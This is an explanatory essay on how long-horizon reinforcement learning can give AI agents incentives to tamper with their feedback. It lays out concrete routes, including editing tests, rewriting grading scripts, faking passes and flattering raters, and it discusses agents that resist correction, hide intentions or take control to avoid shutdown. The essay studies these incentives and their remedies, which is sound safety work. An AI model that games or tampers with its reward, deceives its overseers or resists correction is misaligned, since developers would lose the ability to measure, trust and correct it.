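# Long-horizon reinforcement learning and the incentive to interfere with feedback

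## Rewards, horizons and the channel that carries feedback

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by trial and error. The system acts, something scores the result, and a training algorithm adjusts the system so that whatever led to a high score becomes more likely. Developers have long trained game-playing programs and robots this way, and they now train language models this way to write software and do other jobs that take many steps. The *feedback channel* is everything that carries the score to the algorithm, such as a camera, a log file, a grading program or a person clicking a rating. An agent, meaning a system that takes actions, can often act on the channel as well as on its task. If it makes the channel deliver a higher score than the work deserves, the algorithm still strengthens that behaviour, because the score is the only information it has about the work.

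One version of this worry depends on the length of the training horizon. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (July 31, 2023), Paul Christiano, founder of the non-profit Alignment Research Center, wrote that agents built on chain of thought and decomposition looked like the most plausible route from systems weaker than people to superhuman systems that people can trust. Chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning a model writes before it answers or acts. Decomposition means splitting a task into smaller parts that separate model calls do and an overseer can check. Christiano added that for about seven years, using such agents to supply the feedback for reinforcement learning had seemed to him the easiest path to safety.

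Michael Cohen, another AI safety researcher, replied in the comments that he agreed with the first sentence and thought it counted against the second. He wrote that long-horizon reinforcement learning is a different way to get superhuman systems, and that it encourages an agent to intervene in its feedback if the agent is capable enough. He asked whether it would be safer to rely on chain of thought and decomposition instead. Cohen's preferred alternative to reinforcement learning is imitation learning. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, which he wrote with Hutter, argues that even advanced systems that learn by copying people would likely not cause human extinction. Christiano's answer to Cohen was to use chain of thought and decomposition and then train the results back into the model, a step called distillation.

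Whether Cohen is right depends a good deal on what "long-horizon" and "encourages" mean, and neither word is as plain as it looks.

### The reinforcement learning loop

Reinforcement learning divides time into steps. At step $t$ the agent observes a situation $s_t$ and takes an action $a_t$, and the feedback channel delivers a numerical reward $r_t$. An *episode* is one complete run, from a fresh start to the last step. The agent's *policy*, $\pi$, gives the probability of each action in each situation. In a language model the policy is the network, and a step can be a token (a word fragment) or a whole turn in which the model issues a command and reads the output.

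Training doesn't judge an action only by the reward that arrives with it. It uses the *return*, which adds up the rewards from that step onwards:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The developer picks the *discount factor* $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward that arrives 50 steps later counts for about half a percent of its full value. With $\gamma = 0.99$, it counts for about 60%. At $\gamma = 1$, a reward counts in full however late it comes. Setting $\gamma = 0$ gives *myopic optimisation*, which trains each action only on its immediate reward.

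The learning itself happens in an update to the network's weights, $\theta$. In the simplest family of methods, policy gradients, the update looks like this:

$$\Delta\theta \propto \sum_t (G_t - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Here $b$ is a baseline, typically the average return. The gradient term is the direction in weight space that makes action $a_t$ more likely. The weights move in that direction if the return was above the baseline and in the opposite direction if it was below. The task the developer intended affects the update only through the rewards in $G_t$.

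### One score, from action to weight update

Suppose a company trains a language model to fix bugs. In each episode, the model gets a command line and a code repository with a failing test, and it works for 40 turns. A script then runs the tests and gives a reward of 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise. The score passes through several steps between the model's last command and the change in its weights, and a sufficiently capable model could affect each of them.

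- The tests are files, often in the same repository as the bug. A model that can edit the code can perhaps edit the failing test, or delete it.
- A test runner executes the tests and writes the results to a log. The model's own code runs during this stage, so it could print a line that looks like a pass, or quit early with a code that signals success.
- A grading script reads the log and turns it into a number. If the script sits somewhere the model can write to, the model can rewrite it.
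- Many developers would add a rater here, a person or a second language model that reads the finished change and scores its quality. A comment in the code, addressed to the rater, might raise the rating. If the company also uses such ratings to train a *reward model* (a network that predicts how a rater would score something), a distorted rating can affect the scores of later work too.
- The number then waits in a file or in memory until the training algorithm reads it. A model with access to that location could write a 1 there and ignore everything above.

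*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) gives much the same list in general terms: an agent might interfere with the feedback that trains the reward model, the observations the reward model uses, the code that implements it, or the machine register that holds the reward. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) uses the term *input tampering* for manipulating the reward function's inputs and *feedback tampering* for influencing the users who train a learned reward model.

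*REALab* (2020) points out that standard formulations of reinforcement learning assume the reward an agent observes always matches the true reward, so no action can influence the feedback. Under that assumption, tampering is impossible, and an agent with the highest possible return is by definition the agent that does the task best. The paper attributes part of the problem to two meanings of "reward". Reward as *evaluation* measures how well the policy performs the intended task. It belongs to the task, and the agent can't alter it. Reward as *feedback* is the number that training uses, and it comes from a process in the same world as the agent. In the bug-fixing case, the evaluation is whether the program now works, while the feedback is a digit in a file. Training works because the two usually agree.

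### Gaming a score and tampering with it

A model can earn an undeserved reward of 1 without tampering with the tests, the log or the script that computes the reward. Suppose the failing test checks that a sorting function returns the right answer for three particular lists. The model writes a function that recognises those three lists and returns the stored answers. The test now passes, but the bug is still there. This is *reward gaming*, in which the agent earns a high score through a flaw in what the developer chose to reward.

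If the model instead changes the grading script to output 1 whatever the log contains, that is *tampering*, because the model has changed the channel itself. *Reward hacking* is the umbrella term for both.

The distinction between gaming and tampering matters because they need different fixes. According to *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, a better reward model would in principle solve gaming. If the company tested the sorting function on a thousand random lists, the trick with the stored answers would fail. But those tests wouldn't help if the grading script were rewritten, because tampering changes or bypasses the grading that the company improved.

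*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a toy example in which an agent in a small grid world should learn whether to gather rocks or diamonds. According to *Causal Machine Learning*, the reward function has one parameter for rocks and one for diamonds, and each flips between −1 and +1 when the agent stands on its tile. The user wants diamonds, and when the agent visits the user's tile, the parameters return to the intended values of −1 for rocks and +1 for diamonds. An agent that follows the user's intention leaves the parameter tiles alone and doesn't avoid the user. To keep collecting reward for rocks as well, an agent has to flip the rock parameter and then stay away from the user's tile, which would reset it.

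The line between gaming a reward and tampering with it is harder to draw when the feedback comes from human raters. A chatbot might, for example, manipulate a user into giving a good rating that doesn't reflect the user's interests. Earlier work by Everitt and colleagues classed this as feedback tampering. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) studied cases of this kind and called them *feedback gaming*, because the models exploited a flaw in how users give ratings and didn't alter what the users valued. It reserves "tampering" for deeper and more lasting influence, such as a change in the user's preferences, but concedes that its own cases could be described mathematically either way. That seems a sensible place to draw the line. A flattering comment that wins one generous rating is gaming, and so is the comment to the rater in the bug-fixing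 example. A campaign that lastingly changes the rater's standards is tampering, because those standards are part of the channel that carries feedback.

### Three lengths that go by the name of "horizon"

When people call a job long-horizon, they usually mean the length of the task. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes the cutting edge of reinforcement learning for reasoning as training on longer and longer tasks. It cites a finding by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, that the length of task models can complete was doubling every seven months. METR's "Time Horizon 1.1" (January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. METR measures a task's length by the time a skilled person would need for it, which differs from the number of steps the model takes.

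The *optimisation horizon* is the number of steps, starting with the action itself, whose rewards training uses to evaluate that action. It depends on the training set-up and can be shorter or longer than the task. If an overseer scores each turn of a 40-turn job as it happens, and training uses each score only for its own turn, the task is long but the horizon is one step. A system that picks a viewer's next video makes each choice in an instant, but its horizon is six months if the reward depends on whether the viewer is still subscribed then. The optimisation horizon is the length that matters most directly for Cohen's question, because interference often takes effort now and brings reward later, and the later reward affects training only if it falls within the horizon.

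Another horizon is how far ahead the trained model itself cares about outcomes. Training scores a model only on what happens within episodes, not on what happens to the world or to the model's weights after the last reward. The model might still end up with preferences about those later outcomes, because what a network learns can extend to situations that training never covered. The choice of $\gamma$ does not directly set this horizon. In principle, a model trained on one-step tasks could care about outcomes years ahead, and a model trained on very long tasks could care about nothing past the current job.

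A single reward at the end of the job gives the longest horizon the episode allows, even though there is only one reward to count. With $\gamma = 1$ and one final reward $R$, the return $G_t$ equals $R$ at every step, so every step gets the same weight. If the bug-fixing model passes the tests on 30% of its attempts, the baseline is 0.3, and a pass raises the probability of all 40 turns with a weight of 0.7. Those turns include the one that found the bug, one that listed some files for no reason, and, if it happened, the one that edited the test. Over many attempts, the pointless listing is about as common in failed attempts as in successful ones, so its updates roughly cancel. The updates for the test edit don't cancel, because attempts that contain it nearly always score 1.

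If the developer shortens the horizon, someone also has to score the intermediate steps, or the early steps won't be trained. With a horizon of one step and a single final reward, training changes the model's behavior only on the last step.

The passing tests are an *outcome reward*, which depends on what happens after the agent carries out its actions. For a *process-based reward*, an overseer reads the command the model proposes and judges whether it is a good idea. That judgement is the reward, regardless of how the command turns out. Christiano thinks such rewards are about as safe as imitation, but Cohen is warier. Process-based reward doesn't by itself make training myopic. A developer could collect an overseer's judgement on each of the 40 turns and still train turn 3 on the sum of all the judgements that follow it. Turn 3 would then get credit for anything that makes the overseer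 more generous at turn 20.

Another weakness of a final pass or fail is that it carries at most one bit of information about the whole attempt. For a model that reasons for more than 10,000 tokens before it gets its score, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative puts this at less than 0.0001 bits per token. That is too little to identify which tokens were part of honest work on the task.

### What "encourages" can mean

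The claim that long-horizon training encourages tampering could be about the scores different policies would get, what the training algorithm does, or what happens in the finished model.

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, an agent has an incentive to tamper when, of all the policies it could follow, the one with the highest expected return involves tampering. In the bug-fixing example, a policy that rewrites the grading script gets a 1 every time, provided nobody stops it, and no honest policy can beat that. The paper argues that people can plainly see how such exploits raise the reward, so there is no principled reason why an advanced system designed to maximise reward could not find them too. The argument is hard to fault for a system that maximises reward, but it doesn't show that training a neural network produces one.

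Training strengthens actions the model actually took, so it can reinforce tampering only after the model has tampered during training. Suppose the model would edit the grading script once in a million attempts, and the company trains it on 100,000 attempts. There is about a 90% chance that the edit never happens, and in that case training doesn't find the tampering policy, even though it would score highest. If the rate is one in a thousand, the edit happens around 100 times. Each time, it receives a reward of 1 and becomes slightly more likely on the next attempt.

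A *reward-seeker* is a trained model that chooses actions because it expects them to be rewarded. A model that training has reinforced for editing test files isn't necessarily a reward-seeker. It may have acquired something closer to a habit, so that it edits the file when a test fails, even in ordinary use where nobody computes a reward. A reward-seeker also might never tamper with its feedback. If the company keeps its grading script on a machine the model can't reach, the surest way to get a high score is to fix the bug, and a reward-seeker will do that as long as the script stays out of reach.

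## When interfering with feedback pays, and how horizon and capability change the sum

An agent that maximises reward has reason to tamper with its feedback only if tampering brings more reward than doing the job. That depends on how long the tampering takes, how likely it is to work, and how many later rewards count. A toy calculation of this trade-off supports only part of the claim that longer horizons make tampering more attractive.

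### A break-even calculation

The numbers here are illustrative and describe no real system. Suppose honest work earns an agent an average of $r = 0.6$ per step. The agent can instead spend $k$ steps preparing to take over the feedback channel, and it earns nothing in that time. With probability $p$ the attempt works, and from then on the channel delivers the maximum reward, $R = 1$, at every step. If the attempt fails, the agent earns nothing for the rest of the run. When training counts the rewards of $T$ steps equally, tampering has the higher expected return if

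$$p\,(T-k)\,R > T\,r$$

Take $k = 20$ and $p = 0.9$. Over 40 steps, honest work earns 24 and tampering earns 18 on average. Over 100 steps, honest work earns 60 and tampering earns 72. The two are equal at $T = 60$, where both earn 36. In general the break-even horizon is

$$T^* = \frac{k\,pR}{pR - r}$$

and it exists only if $pR$ is greater than $r$. With $p = 0.65$ it rises to 260 steps. With $p$ at 0.6 or below, no horizon is long enough, because even after the preparation is over the agent expects to earn no more per step than it would from honest work. It never makes up the 20 steps it lost.

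The discounted version behaves the same way. In a run with no fixed end, honest work is worth $r/(1-\gamma)$ and tampering is worth $p\gamma^k R/(1-\gamma)$. The denominators cancel, so tampering wins when

$$\gamma^k > \frac{r}{pR}$$

For $k = 20$ and $p = 0.9$, that means a discount factor above about 0.98.

| Steps to set up ($k$) | Chance of success ($p$) | Break-even horizon ($T$) | Break-even discount factor ($\gamma$) |
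|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.9 | 60 | 0.980 |
| 20 | 0.65 | 260 | 0.996 |
| 20 | 0.6 or less | none | none |
| 5 | 0.9 | 15 | 0.922 |
| 0 | 0.9 | pays at any horizon | pays at any value |

A longer horizon makes tampering worthwhile only if the agent is capable enough for the odds to favour an attempt. Above that point, speed matters more than reliability. Raising $p$ from 0.9 to 1 lowers the break-even horizon only from 60 steps to 50, while cutting the preparation from 20 steps to 5 lowers it from 60 to 15. If tampering takes no preparation, the length of the horizon doesn't matter. An agent that can edit a test file and get the higher reward in the same step gains from it even under myopic optimisation.

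Capability also affects $r$, the reward per step from honest work. If a more capable agent earns 0.9 per step honestly, a takeover with a 90% chance of success never has a higher expected return. Whether the incentive to interfere grows with capability depends on whether the agent improves faster at its job or at breaking the feedback channel. The worrying cases are tasks that stay hard to do honestly and impossible tasks, where only tampering can earn reward.

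The cut-off at $p = 0.6$ also depends on the assumption that failure is final. Suppose instead that the agent loses only the 20 steps when an attempt fails, then goes back to honest work. Tampering now has the higher expected reward when $(T-k)\,(pR + (1-p)r)$ is greater than $Tr$. For any $p$ above zero, this holds once the horizon is long enough. With only a 10% chance of success, tampering breaks even at 320 steps. A developer who blocks tampering but lets the run continue normally therefore removes much less of the incentive than one who also gives the run a low score.

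The bug-fixing model gets one reward, at the end of its 40 turns, so spending turns on tampering doesn't in itself reduce its reward. If the model passes the tests honestly on 30% of attempts, tampering has a higher expected reward when it fits into the episode and has more than a 30% chance of working. That threshold doesn't depend directly on the number of turns. Longer jobs can still make tampering more attractive, mainly because they tend to be harder, which lowers the honest pass rate, and because they leave room for more elaborate tampering.

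### Longer horizons can also remove an incentive

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, make a similar calculation for systems that can change what people like. In one example, a recommender can turn a user, Bob, into a conspiracy theorist. The first conspiracy post brings a reward of −100 because Bob dislikes it, and each later one brings +100 because he has come to like them. After two steps the recommender has only made up its loss, so influencing Bob yields a net gain from the third step on.

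They also prove a more general result for settings with no randomness and two possible reward functions, where the second cannot change back to the first. If the best average reward after the influence is higher than the best average without it, the influence is optimal when the horizon is long enough. Leaving out randomness amounts to setting $p = 1$, so the theorem covers an agent whose attempt is sure to work but does not establish whether a weaker agent should try.

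In Carroll and colleagues' clickbait example, however, a longer horizon weakens the incentive. A misleading headline gets a click now but loses the viewer's trust later, so it increases total reward over one step but not over longer horizons. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no choice of horizon is guaranteed to remove every incentive to influence people. A longer horizon helps with clickbait because the lost trust reduces later clicks. After a successful takeover of the feedback channel, the reward stays at its maximum whatever happens to the work, so a longer horizon adds no later loss of reward unless someone notices and steps in.

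Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, models an AI agent that can seize control so that people can't shut it down. The agent receives a constant reward $r$ per step and faces a fixed chance of shutdown at each step. Taking over carries a one-time penalty $C$ and removes the risk for good. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a 1% chance of shutdown per step, staying under human control is worth about $50r$ and taking over is worth $99r - C$, so the agent does better by taking over if $C$ is below roughly $49r$. Lowering the discount factor to 0.9 makes staying under human control better even if $C$ is zero.

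Saklakov assumes that the takeover always succeeds. If it could fail and leave the agent with nothing, then at a discount factor of 0.99 it would need slightly better than even odds to be worth trying, even if the attempt itself didn't reduce the agent's reward. Saklakov concludes in the abstract that an AGI with enough capability and a long enough time horizon will confront people by default unless strong alignment or institutional measures prevent it. The formula supports the claim about time horizon, but Saklakov simply assumes the capability.

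*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) likewise argues that a simple agent may only learn to associate reward with doing what people ask, but a smarter one could work out that controlling the reward mechanism would give it maximum reward at every step, even when it can't do what people ask. Such an agent might put off collecting reward until it could tamper safely, working for people in the meantime only to avoid suspicion. In the toy example, if $p$ is above 0.6, an agent that keeps earning its usual 0.6 during the 20 preparation steps does better by tampering at any horizon longer than 20 steps.

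That argument assumes that training maximises the sum of all future rewards. In most current training, the sum runs only to the end of the episode, so $T$ is just the number of steps left in it.

### Finding an incentive in a diagram

Nobody knows $p$ or $k$ precisely for a real system. *Causal influence diagrams* don't require these values because they show only what can affect what. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for the rewards or other utility it maximises, and circles for everything else. A solid arrow from one shape to another means the first can causally affect the second. A dotted arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides.

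Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use these diagrams to define an *instrumental control incentive*. Roughly, an agent has one over a variable $X$ if it could change its utility by choosing its effect on $X$ separately from all its other effects. More exactly, for every optimal policy there must be a difference between two expected utilities:

$$\mathbb{E}[U_{X_d}] \neq \mathbb{E}[U]$$

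The right-hand side is the agent's expected utility under its policy. On the left, $X$ takes the value it would have had under some decision $d$, while the decision's other effects stay as they were. Both expectations are conditional on what the agent observes. The paper proves that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a chain of arrows runs from the decision through $X$ to the utility.

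A recommender that earns reward for clicks can have a control incentive over a user's opinions, because the posts it picks can change those opinions and the opinions affect clicks. The user's original opinions also affect clicks, but the recommender can't change them, so it has no control incentive over them. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the recommender for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts from the original opinions. The recommender is then still rewarded for posts the user would like, but its reward no longer depends on the changed opinions. If the model learned from people whose opinions the recommender had already shifted, though, the reward would still reflect some of that influence.

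A control incentive is possible only if the diagram has a path, whatever the numbers are, but a path doesn't guarantee an incentive. The diagrams also don't show which of two incentives is stronger. In the toy example, tampering is never worthwhile for an agent with a 50% chance of success after 20 steps of work and always worthwhile for one that is certain to succeed at once, yet both agents have the same diagram.

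The definition also concerns optimal policies, and a particular trained agent may have learned something else. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) therefore separates what an agent intends, meaning the outcomes that explain why it chose its policy, from what it has an incentive to control. The same path test helps in comparing training methods. *MONA* (2025) applies it to myopic optimisation, which removes control incentives over later steps but keeps those over the current one.

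### Changing the reward function, or what it sees

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, by Everitt, Hutter, Kumar and Krakovna, applies the test to the rocks-and-diamonds world. The agent pushes objects into a goal area, and its reward at step $t$ is

$$R_t = \theta^{\text{diamond}}_t \times (\text{diamonds in the goal area}) + \theta^{\text{rock}}_t \times (\text{rocks in the goal area})$$

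The two parameters, written $\theta$, start with the wrong values, so at first the agent earns reward for rocks instead of diamonds. The diagram shows two kinds of path from the agent's first action to its later rewards. One goes through the objects in the goal area, which is how the user wants the agent to earn reward. The other goes through the values of $\theta$, which the agent can also influence. The best policy for a standard reinforcement learning agent uses both paths. It sets both parameters to +1 and then collects both rocks and diamonds.

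An exception is a reward function that already gives the maximum reward in every state, since the agent gains nothing by changing it. In the toy example, this happens when $r$ equals $R$.

In a second version of the world, the agent can't change the reward function but can change its input. The agent sees only four tiles, and its reward depends on the diamonds in its latest view of the goal area. Certain tiles add a fake diamond or a fake rock to the view, and the fake moves with the agent, like a picture taped to a camera lens. The agent earns the most by filling its view with fake diamonds and walking to the goal area, where the reward function, still working correctly, counts the fakes as diamonds.

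In the bug-fixing example, rewriting the grading script changes the reward function, while printing a fake pass changes only the script's input.

When an agent and its reward function share a sensor, faking the sensor's input also deprives the agent of accurate information. A robot that tapes a picture over its only camera can no longer see where it is going. If the reward function has its own camera, the robot can cover that one and still see. In this respect, a separate grader that the model can affect but doesn't rely on is worse than a shared one.

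### Judging the future by today's reward function

Everitt, Hutter, Kumar and Krakovna propose a change to what the agent maximises, which they call *current-reward-function optimisation*. A standard agent adds up the rewards it expects to receive, so each future state gets its score from whatever reward function is in place by then. The modified agent predicts future states and scores all of them with the function in place now:

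$$\text{standard: } \sum_t R(S_t;\theta_t) \qquad\qquad \text{current function: } \sum_t R(S_t;\theta_{\text{now}})$$

The paper traces the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who needed it for programs that can rewrite any part of their own code, including their reward function. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) describes the same design as an agent that simulates different policies and scores the results with its current or initial reward function.

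Suppose the takeover in the toy example consists of rewriting the reward function. A standard agent values each step after a successful takeover at 1. An agent that judges future steps by its current reward function values those steps at 0, because nobody is doing the job. Its payoff from tampering is then $p(T-k) \times 0$, which is less than $Tr$ for every $p$, every $k$ and every horizon. Locking the grading script away only lowers $p$, and a more capable agent may find a way to raise it again. An agent that uses its current function has nothing to gain from editing the script, even if it can do so freely, so this remedy can hold at any level of capability, provided the agent actually maximises this sum.

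The remedy leaves another incentive, because the reward function in place tomorrow will guide what the agent does tomorrow. An agent that takes this into account has a reason to keep its current function from changing. In the rocks-and-diamonds world, the best policy for such an agent is to avoid the user, who would correct the function, and keep gathering rocks. It no longer inflates its reward, but it resists correction, which the paper also counts as tampering. Another version of the agent plans as though it would always follow its current function, even though later changes will redirect it. That version has no reason to avoid the user or touch the parameter tiles, so it accepts the correction and gathers diamonds.

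Even the second version depends on conditions that may fail outside a grid world. The reward function must affect the world only through the agent's actions. If other people could read it, for example, the agent might have a reason to change it in order to look cooperative. The function's score must also depend on the state of the world and not on which reward function is in place. Finally, the function has to be a good one, since an agent that faithfully pursues a bad one still does the wrong thing.

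When the reward comes from a person's preferences, it isn't even obvious that the current reward function should determine which outcomes are best. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot that learns what a user, Charlie, wants while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. If it were trained over long conversations to satisfy those initial preferences, it would keep encouraging the patterns, even though Charlie would otherwise have come to question them. Judging outcomes by the initial preferences can also make it optimal to change them. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man wants above all to be a poet, though being one would make him miserable. An assistant that serves his initial ambition would push him to become a poet who hates being one.

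The remedy doesn't deal with fake inputs either. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) proves that an agent won't change its utility function if it foresees the effects of modifying itself and judges them by its current utility function. It also points out that the proof doesn't rule out the agent changing the observations that go into the function. Today's reward function would still give full marks to a future view full of fake diamonds, so each tampered step in the toy example is still worth 1. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* suggests basing reward on the agent's own beliefs about the world instead. An agent that taped the pictures to the lens itself would presumably still believe that there is no diamond behind them. This works only if the reward function reads those beliefs correctly and the observations eventually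 reveal whether the job got done.

There is some evidence that the basic idea works on small problems. *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, a post by Everitt, Kumar and Hutter about an early version of this work, describes an experiment in a similar rocks-and-diamonds world. The standard agent soon learned to tamper and collected more reward. The agent that used its current reward function didn't tamper and did much better at the actual task, gathering diamonds.

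In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) turn the idea into an add-on for standard algorithms that learn the value of actions. They write that no earlier work evaluated it in practice, which slightly understates the gridworld experiment. Their method treats each new experience as something that might corrupt the agent. If the reward differs enough from what the agent's learned reward model predicts, the method trains two temporary copies of the agent, one with the new experience and one without. It then scores both copies with the agent's present estimate of long-run reward and discards the experience if including it lowers the score.

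In their version of rocks and diamonds, a switch raises the observed reward for a rock from −1 to +10. Across all four grid worlds and three simulated robotics tasks they tried, the standard agent learned to exploit flaws like this one, while the modified agent ended up performing about as well as an agent trained on the true reward.

The researchers had help that a developer might not have. The method needs a starting set of experiences with no hacking in them, which the researchers collected for the grid worlds in safe copies without the flaw. By default, they also simulated the futures with the environment's true dynamics. In one grid world, a bucket fakes the input by making every tomato look watered, so they gave the method a model of the world without the illusion. That fits the theory, since judging by the current reward function shouldn't be enough when the input is false.

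### Why standard training of language models does something else

Policy-gradient training never scores predicted futures with the current reward function. Suppose the bug-fixing model rewrites the grading script at turn 12 and the new script outputs a 1 at turn 40. The training algorithm treats that 1 like any other. To apply the remedy, it would have to score the resulting code with the script that was in place before turn 12.

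That requires a model that can predict the results of different policies, and a reward function that the agent can apply to those predictions. Everitt, Kumar and Hutter thought most algorithms that plan with such a model could be converted fairly easily, and that algorithms without one would be harder to convert. Standard reinforcement learning for language models is one of the harder cases, because it learns from finished attempts. A language model may well predict the consequences of its commands while it reasons, but the training update doesn't make it judge those predictions by the original script. The update reinforces whatever judgement led to a high score.

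A developer can prevent some tampering by keeping clean copies of the tests and the grading script on another machine and scoring the finished code there. Edits to the model's own copies then don't affect the reward. But the submitted code runs during the tests, so it can still print a fake pass. The clean copies are also safe only while the model can't reach them. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* casts doubt on whether this kind of isolation will keep working indefinitely as agents become more capable.

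Language models that learn from human ratings can be even further from the remedy. The standard training method, in which people compare finished answers, resembles judging by the final reward function. Raters decide after reading the answer, so flattery or a well-placed omission can affect them before they give a rating, and a model can gain from influencing them even at a horizon of a single step. Carroll and colleagues think one plausible way of training language models over long horizons would resemble judging everything by the initial reward function, which is close to the remedy.

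## Why reward data cannot tell an agent whether the goal is the task or the signal

An agent can judge imagined futures by today's reward function only if it has such a function. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) studies an agent that lacks one and must work out what earns reward from its record of actions, observations and rewards. The paper argues that this record fits two conclusions equally well: that reward comes from doing the task, as people hope the agent will conclude, and that the goal is to have the reward sent. It also argues that a sufficiently advanced agent would have reason to find out which is right.

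### A box, a camera and a piece of paper

The paper's example assumes away the problem of choosing what to reward. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that measures, without error, how good the world is compared with how good it could be. A camera films the box, a program reads the digits in the image, and the agent gets that number as its reward. The number on the box has no flaw for the agent to exploit, but the agent can still tamper with what the camera films.

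At least two hypotheses explain the rewards the agent has received so far. In Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, a podcast interview, Cohen calls them the *distal* and the *proximal* model, because one puts the source of reward far from the agent's own computation and the other puts it close by. If $b_t$ is the number on the box at step $t$ and $c_t$ is the number the camera sees, they are:

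$$\text{box hypothesis: } r_t = b_t \qquad\qquad \text{camera hypothesis: } r_t = c_t$$

While nothing stands between the box and the camera, $b_t$ equals $c_t$ and both hypotheses predict every reward exactly. An agent that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule multiplies the odds between them by how well each predicted the latest reward:

$$\frac{P(\text{camera} \mid r_t)}{P(\text{box} \mid r_t)} = \frac{P(\text{camera})}{P(\text{box})} \times \frac{P(r_t \mid \text{camera})}{P(r_t \mid \text{box})}$$

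The last fraction is 1 every time, so a million ordinary rewards leave the odds exactly where they started.

*The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, Cohen and Hutter's article in The Conversation, describes how the agent could test the two hypotheses. The agent puts a piece of paper with a different number on it between the box and the camera. Suppose the box shows 0.6 and the paper shows 1. The box hypothesis predicts a reward of 0.6, and the camera hypothesis predicts 1. The agent receives 1 because its reward comes from the camera's picture. It therefore rejects the box hypothesis and starts maximising the number the camera records.

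As long as the agent's reward comes through the camera, covering the lens can refute the hypothesis that the box is the source of reward, but can never confirm it. Other hypotheses place the source even closer to the agent, such as in the signal on a wire behind the camera. Changing that signal would refute the camera hypothesis in the same way. The last hypothesis in the series is that the goal is the reward signal itself, and as Cohen and colleagues write in the abstract, "no observation can refute that".

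For the model that fixes bugs, the box corresponds to whether the program works, and the camera corresponds to the log that the grading script reads. An ordinary pass fits both the hypothesis that reward depends on the program working and the hypothesis that it depends on the log. If the tests crash but the log still records a pass, the reward of 1 fits only the second hypothesis.

Cohen says in the interview that if we tell an agent in words to make the world better, someone still has to turn those words into a rule for choosing actions. He says he hasn't seen a convincing proposal for doing so, though he doesn't call it impossible. Language models now take instructions in plain English, but when developers use reinforcement learning to make a model follow instructions better, they score whether it followed them, and the model receives that score through a feedback channel too.

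Changing the type of feedback doesn't obviously help either. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, the agent gets no rewards. It watches recordings of what people do, infers what they were trying to achieve, and pursues that. The recordings fit the hypothesis that people act to get things they value, but also the hypothesis that they act so that human-looking behaviour ends up in the agent's data, since that has happened every time. An agent that believed the second hypothesis would try to control the recordings. Cohen does think an agent might be more likely to dismiss the odd hypothesis here than in the camera example.

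### The six assumptions

Cohen and colleagues derive their conclusion from six numbered assumptions. Cohen goes through them at length in an essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*. In plain words they are:

| | Assumption | Concerns | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent comes up with hypotheses about its environment, including where reward comes from, at least as well as a person | Capability | It may never think of the camera hypothesis |
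| 2 | It understands what a test would cost and what the answer would be worth, and acts rationally on that | Capability and how it makes decisions | It may leave the question open |
| 3 | It has no large built-in bias towards the box hypothesis | Built-in bias | It finds the camera hypothesis too unlikely to test |
| 4 | A test is possible, and cheap according to both hypotheses | Horizon and access to the channel | The test costs more than the answer is worth |
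| 5 | If no theoretical argument could rule something out, an agent with enough possible actions can probably do it | The environment | Lasting control of the channel may be out of reach |
| 6 | A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a weaker one at any game it is possible to win | Capability compared with people's | People may stop it |

The first four lead the agent to test and adopt the camera hypothesis, and the last two are needed for this to end in disaster.

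In Cohen's essay, a "sufficiently advanced" agent is one that could take over the world if it wanted to. Cohen doesn't claim that merely human-level AI poses an existential risk, except by helping to build something more capable. The argument is therefore not a prediction about the language models that people use now.

The second assumption fails for a *pessimistic* agent that Cohen designed. The agent keeps many plausible hypotheses and judges each course of action by the one that predicts the worst result. When every option looks bad, it asks a human mentor to act instead. At least one hypothesis would probably predict a low reward for an unfamiliar action such as covering the camera, so the agent wouldn't try it. Cohen proved that an idealised version eventually does at least as well as its mentor.

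A small calculation shows how the built-in bias, the cost of testing and the horizon work together. Let $q$ be the probability that the agent gives the camera hypothesis, $c$ the reward it gives up to run the test, and $g$ the extra reward per step that it could get by controlling the camera. With $N$ steps left after the test, and ignoring the cost and risk of taking control, which the break-even calculation above covers, the test is worth running when

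$$q\,g\,N > c$$

Suppose the agent must give up one step of honest work, and its reward of 0.6, to run the test, and controlling the camera would raise the reward per step from 0.6 to 1. If the agent thinks the two hypotheses are equally likely, testing raises its expected total reward when more than 3 steps remain. If it gives the camera hypothesis a 1% chance, more than 150 steps must remain. At one in a billion, more than 1.5 billion must remain. Cohen similarly told the podcast Hear This Idea that there is no point in testing if one hypothesis is a billion times more likely than the other and only the next five rewards matter.

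For an agent with an unlimited horizon, any $q$ above zero is enough. Long-horizon training encourages interference in the sense that a longer horizon makes it worthwhile to investigate even unlikely ideas about where reward comes from.

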